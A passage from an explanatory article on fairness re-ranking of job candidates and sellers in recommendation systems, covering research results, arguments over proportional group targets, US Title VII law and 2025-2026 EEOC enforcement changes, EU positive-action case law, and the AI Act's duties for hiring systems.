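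Raising the new brand's expected gain would fix this, so it matters who sets that number. Tu and colleagues suggest that the platform and the sellers negotiate it, and that sellers who pay higher promotional fees could expect more, which would make the target partly something sellers pay for.

Tu and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets of product and business reviews, with 72 to 533 providers each. A simple greedy method, similar to the largest-deficit method but based on gains, had the best result on one dataset and came close to the best on the other three. Their own method was much better at giving each provider its preferred mix of views and sales. On musical instruments, the correlation between the mix providers wanted and what they received was 0.69, compared with 0.12 for the greedy method. Because the researchers drew the providers' needs at random, the tests show that an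 algorithm can serve varied needs but don't show whether real sellers have such needs.

This approach is harder to apply to job candidates grouped by gender or race. A company can state what it wants from a ranking, but women as a group have no single preference between being seen and being hired.

### The case for and against group targets

Geyik and colleagues defend representative lists as part of LinkedIn's goal to create economic opportunity for everyone in the global workforce. They add that customers wanted help finding diverse candidates. Proportional lists can also correct for scores that underrate one group.

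The main objection is that re-ranking treats people with the same score differently. In the running example, the largest-deficit method produces A B A B A B and leaves out a member of A who scores 0.86. If that person belonged to B and the target stayed the same, they would rank fourth.

Celis and colleagues acknowledge that their constrained ranking method, which enforces group limits, can give two items of equal value very different chances of being shown. They accept this for web pages but say that ranking people may need further thought, because a person's chance of being near the top would no longer depend only on their value.

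Defenders reply that equal scores don't show equal ability if the model underrates one group. If the model had underrated everyone in B by 0.03, sorting by corrected scores would produce DetGreedy's list, A A B A B A. No uniform correction produces A B A B A B, so uniform underrating cannot fully justify that list.

Critics can answer that a company with evidence of biased scores should correct the scores, as LinkedIn did for one of its recommendation features. That removes the measured error without forcing the list toward a fixed share. But it requires reliable data on how people perform, and Fabris and colleagues describe evidence that stereotypes also distort supervisors' ratings of women and black employees.

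Others object that proportional targets do too little. Hiring tools treat experience as a qualification, and past segregation affects who has it. Fabris and colleagues distinguish horizontal segregation, in which groups work in different fields, from vertical segregation, in which some groups rarely reach senior jobs. If women are 25% of the matches for these reasons, a 25% target preserves the effect of that segregation.

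Defenders can reply that a re-ranker cannot create qualified candidates. In the earlier example, a 40% target would use up B's qualified members by position 375. Enlarging the pool takes training, wider recruitment and better filters. But exposure also leads to jobs, and jobs provide the experience that recruiters later search for, so matching today's pool can slow its growth. The share of matches is easier to defend as a way to keep the ranking from adding to existing inequality than as a remedy for it.

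### What US law settles

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers and employment agencies from discriminating against any individual because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Several points are settled:

- Title VII doesn't require an employer to favor a group because that group is under-represented (section 703(j)).
- An employer breaks the law if race or sex was a motivating factor in an employment decision, even if other factors also played a part (section 703(m)).
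- Employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or otherwise alter the results, by race or sex (section 703(l)).
- An employer that takes race-based action to avoid liability for unequal results needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, as the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).
- Majority and minority plaintiffs face the same standard of evidence. The Supreme Court decided this unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

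Two older decisions allow some voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a training program for black workers. Black workers had under 2% of the plant's skilled craft jobs, while 39% of the area's workforce was black.

In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a county agency's decision to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. At the time, none of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The Court found that the agency's affirmative action plan addressed a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated type of job, treated sex as one factor among several, did not unnecessarily harm other workers, and sought to reach a balanced workforce, not to maintain one permanently. For jobs that need special training, the Court compared the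 workforce with the qualified people in the labor market, a benchmark closer to a merit target than to a population share.

A re-ranker like LinkedIn's would be harder to defend on these grounds. It balances every search without checking whether the employer has an imbalance, and it has no end date. A defender could answer that it only orders a list and leaves the hiring decision to the employer.

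### US enforcement since 2025

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII against private employers. In March 2025, the EEOC and the Justice Department warned employers about discrimination in diversity programs. Under the EEOC's *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2025), an employment action may be unlawful if race or sex even partly motivated it, and "balancing" a workforce by such traits is unlawful. A longer companion document covers earlier stages of hiring. CAPLAW's *New EEOC Technical Assistance on DEI in the Workplace* (2025) explains that placing people in a candidate pool, or excluding them from it, because of a protected trait can support a Title VII claim.

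Federal policy then changed further in the summer of 2026:

- **June 4:** EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) made quotas a priority for enforcement, including "aspirational goals" that work as quotas. Its examples include diverse-slate policies and methods of evaluating candidates that consider protected traits. The EEOC also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral practices that produce unequal results.
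- **June 9:** The Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race.
- **June 29:** The EEOC (2026) voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, arguing that they conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions.

The rescission took effect on July 6. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, companies can no longer defend new actions by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for labor law, objected that the guidelines had given employers clear rules for nearly 50 years (Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, *Scott Condemns Rescission of Affirmative Action Guidance*, 2026).

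None of this changed the statute. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidance* explains that *Weber* and *Johnson* remain binding unless the Supreme Court revisits them. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, which challenge unequal results, and that some states have strengthened their own laws.

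A company can therefore face legal risk whether or not it re-ranks. If it ranks by score and women end up near the bottom, an applicant can sue over the unequal result. If it re-ranks by sex, an applicant who moves down can sue for intentional discrimination, and federal agencies are now much more likely to support the second claim. Measuring the skew of a list is less risky than changing the order, because it doesn't affect anyone's position. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the June opinion complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for bias.

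### What US courts have yet to decide

The future of *Weber* and *Johnson* is the largest open question. The EEOC plans to prioritize cases that would test the two rulings against recent decisions, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the Justice Department is challenging both. JD Supra's *EEOC Consolidates Power, Signaling Aggressive, ‘America First’ Agenda Enforcement* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Minnesota's affirmative action rules, which include numerical goals, are discriminatory.

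It is also unclear how Title VII applies to a search tool. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer must show some harm to the terms of employment, but the harm need not be significant. The Court did not address whether a candidate who falls from third to fifth place in a recruiter's search has suffered such harm. It is unclear, too, whether a relevance score is an "employment-related test". If it is, Title VII's ban on altering test results by race or sex might cover re-ranking directly.

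The company that provides the tool may be liable as well as the employer. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The judge rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency.

### Positive action in the EU

EU law generally requires equal treatment but lets member states adopt measures that give an under-represented sex "specific advantages" at work (Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). Two directives from 2000 allow positive action for other traits, including race, age and disability. These provisions are addressed to member states, so a private company has to check what its national law permits.

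The EU's Court of Justice set the main limits in four cases about public-sector jobs:

| Case | Rule under review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatically prefer an equally qualified woman where women are under-represented | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same preference, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Lawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Guarantee qualified women an interview where women are under-represented | Lawful |
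| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one | Unlawful |

If a re-ranked list determined who got a job, it would probably fail these tests, because its preference is automatic and can put a lower-scoring candidate first. But a recruiter's search comes before the hiring decision, so it is more like the interview rule in *Badeck*, which the Court accepted because it gave qualified women an additional opportunity without guaranteeing the outcome. The comparison is imperfect, because an employer can add an interview for a woman without canceling a man's, but moving one candidate up a list moves another down. None of the four cases involved an automated ranking, so the legality of proportional candidate lists remains open.

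### The AI Act's duties for hiring systems

The EU's AI Act treats systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Some systems that perform only narrow tasks are exempt, but not if they profile people, so a tool that scores candidates from their career histories would normally count as high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers that use such a system must assign trained staff to supervise it and must tell workers and candidates about its use. The Act sets no target for group shares and doesn't require proportional lists.

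These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported on July 27 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027. Existing discrimination law applies to hiring software in the meantime.

A re-ranker also needs to know each candidate's group, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Auditing a ranking fits that purpose more easily than reordering candidates in every search.
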